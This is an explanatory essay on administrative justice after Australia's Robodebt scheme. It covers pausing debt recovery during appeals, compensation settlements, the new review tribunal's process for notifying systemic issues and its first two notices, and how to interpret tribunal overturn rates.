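Suspending collection during an appeal limits the harm and gives the agency a reason to decide quickly. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommends that the benefits agency generally not recover a debt while someone disputes it. A judge in Michigan later barred the unemployment agency from collecting overpayments during an appeal, according to The Michigan Star's *Audit*. The Dutch inquiry found that money recovered from wrongly paid benefits had given agencies an incentive to look for fraud even where there was none. Pausing collection during an appeal would weaken that incentive.

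Compensation afterwards is also slow and can go wrong. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026) approved a new settlement six years after the scheme ended, because evidence from the Royal Commission had reopened the first one. The scheme has now cost the government more than $2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). NL Times (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that 20,000 parents in the Netherlands wrongly received compensation as victims.

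### An escalation path for repeated reversals

Australia replaced its tribunal in October 2024 and gave the new one a way to report patterns of error. *Identifying and notifying systemic issues* (Kyrou, 2026), written by the new tribunal's president, describes how this works in practice.

1. Any member or employee who notices a pattern can report it to a senior colleague, who informs the president.
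2. The president asks the head of the agency for comments.
3. If he is satisfied that the problem is systemic, he sends a notice to the agency, the responsible minister and the Administrative Review Council, which monitors the review system, and publishes it.
4. The agency or minister has three months to tell the council what they have done or plan to do.
5. The council decides whether to hold an inquiry.

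The tribunal must publish decisions that involve significant legal conclusions, and it can order the department to attend a hearing. A panel that includes the president or a deputy can issue guidance that most other members must consider.

In his 2024 speech, Kyrou argued that under these rules the tribunal would have acted against Robodebt by March 2017. That seems plausible, but he also acknowledged that the department could have avoided a senior panel ruling by offering to settle the case.

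The path also depends on somebody noticing a pattern among more than 65,000 cases a year. A count of similar rulings could serve as a second trigger. An automatic alert to the president after 20 rulings against averaging would have come before more than 400 further such rulings. Nothing in the path stops a faulty method by default, either. An agency has to reply within three months, but it can keep using the method while the council considers the reply.

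Agencies need a similar path for escalating decisions internally. The Royal Commission recommended a system for bringing significant tribunal decisions to senior officials, including the secretary. In its *Statement of Commitment learning from merits review*, Services Australia, which pays the benefits, has promised a legal review of every decision that the tribunal changes.

### Has Australia learned from Robodebt?

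The two notices the president had issued by July 2026 are early tests of whether the reforms work. The first concerned a different income calculation from the one used in Robodebt. When a person's pay period overlaps two benefit fortnights, the department must decide which fortnight the income belongs to. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found in December 2023 that the benefits agency had made this decision unlawfully from at least 2003 to 2020. Three years after discovering the problem, the agencies could not say how many people it had affected.

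The department adopted a new interpretation of the old law, but the tribunal rejected it in a test case in August 2024. The recipient appealed because the tribunal had rejected his interpretation too. During the appeal, the department paused most similar cases but kept applying its own interpretation when people with compelling reasons asked for a decision. In *Notice of Systemic Issue No 1 of 2024*, Kyrou (2024) asked whether an agency may keep applying an interpretation after the tribunal has rejected it.

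The Administrative Review Council took 18 months to answer. Its *Statement of Position on Agency Implementation of Court and Tribunal Decisions* (2026) advises that an agency may appeal a ruling, seek a stay or pause similar cases, but otherwise has to apply it. The council also mentions another agency that publicly refused to follow a court's interpretation while appealing.

The High Court decided in 2026 that the department's interpretation was right. An agency may therefore have good reasons to dispute a ruling, and forcing it to accept every first ruling as final would repeat the tribunal's mistakes in later cases. The department also behaved much better than it had under Robodebt. It argued a test case openly, told people about the appeal, and had paused recovery of potentially affected debts since October 2023, according to the Department of Social Services.

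The Australian Government's *Legislative Approach to Income Apportionment* (2025) sets out a plan to make the earlier, unlawful calculations lawful retrospectively and to create a resolution scheme for people with affected debts. Changing the law retrospectively avoids recalculating many old cases, but it removes a ground on which people could have contested their debts.

The second notice, the Administrative Review Tribunal's *Notice of Systemic Issue No 1 of 2025* (2025), is more worrying. It concerns automated deductions from tax refunds to recover alleged overpayments of family benefits. The process does not account for people's circumstances, including whether they already have an agreed repayment plan. A mother who is repaying $50 a fortnight as agreed could lose a $1,500 refund that she needs for rent.

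The notice does not tell the person who receives it how to seek a review. Both agencies argue that the deduction is not a decision that the tribunal can review, much as SCHUFA argued that its credit scores were not decisions. Yet the Royal Commission had recommended a clear path to review wherever government uses automated decisions.

In this case, the new escalation path did bring the problem to light, when an employee in the tribunal's registry noticed that the cases looked alike and reported them. The Administrative Review Council opened an inquiry in November 2025. According to its *Meeting of ARC 29 July 2026* (2026), the council was still working on its recommendations eight months later, while a bill before parliament addressed part of the problem.

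Internal reviews, the stage before an appeal to the tribunal, remain harder to examine. The Administrative Review Council's *Social Security Issues Paper* notes that Services Australia does not publish how many people request them or how many succeed. The law also sets no deadline for completing them.

Published tribunal figures need careful reading. The share of first-stage cases in which the tribunal changed a benefit decision rose from 26% in 2022–23 to 49% in 2023–24, and Services Australia pointed to rulings on its old income calculations. But the share rose partly because the number of cases fell by more than a third. The number of changed decisions rose by only 19%, from 1,954 to 2,333. A sudden jump in the overturn rate is a good reason to investigate, but investigators still have to read the rulings to find out which method, if any, is at fault.
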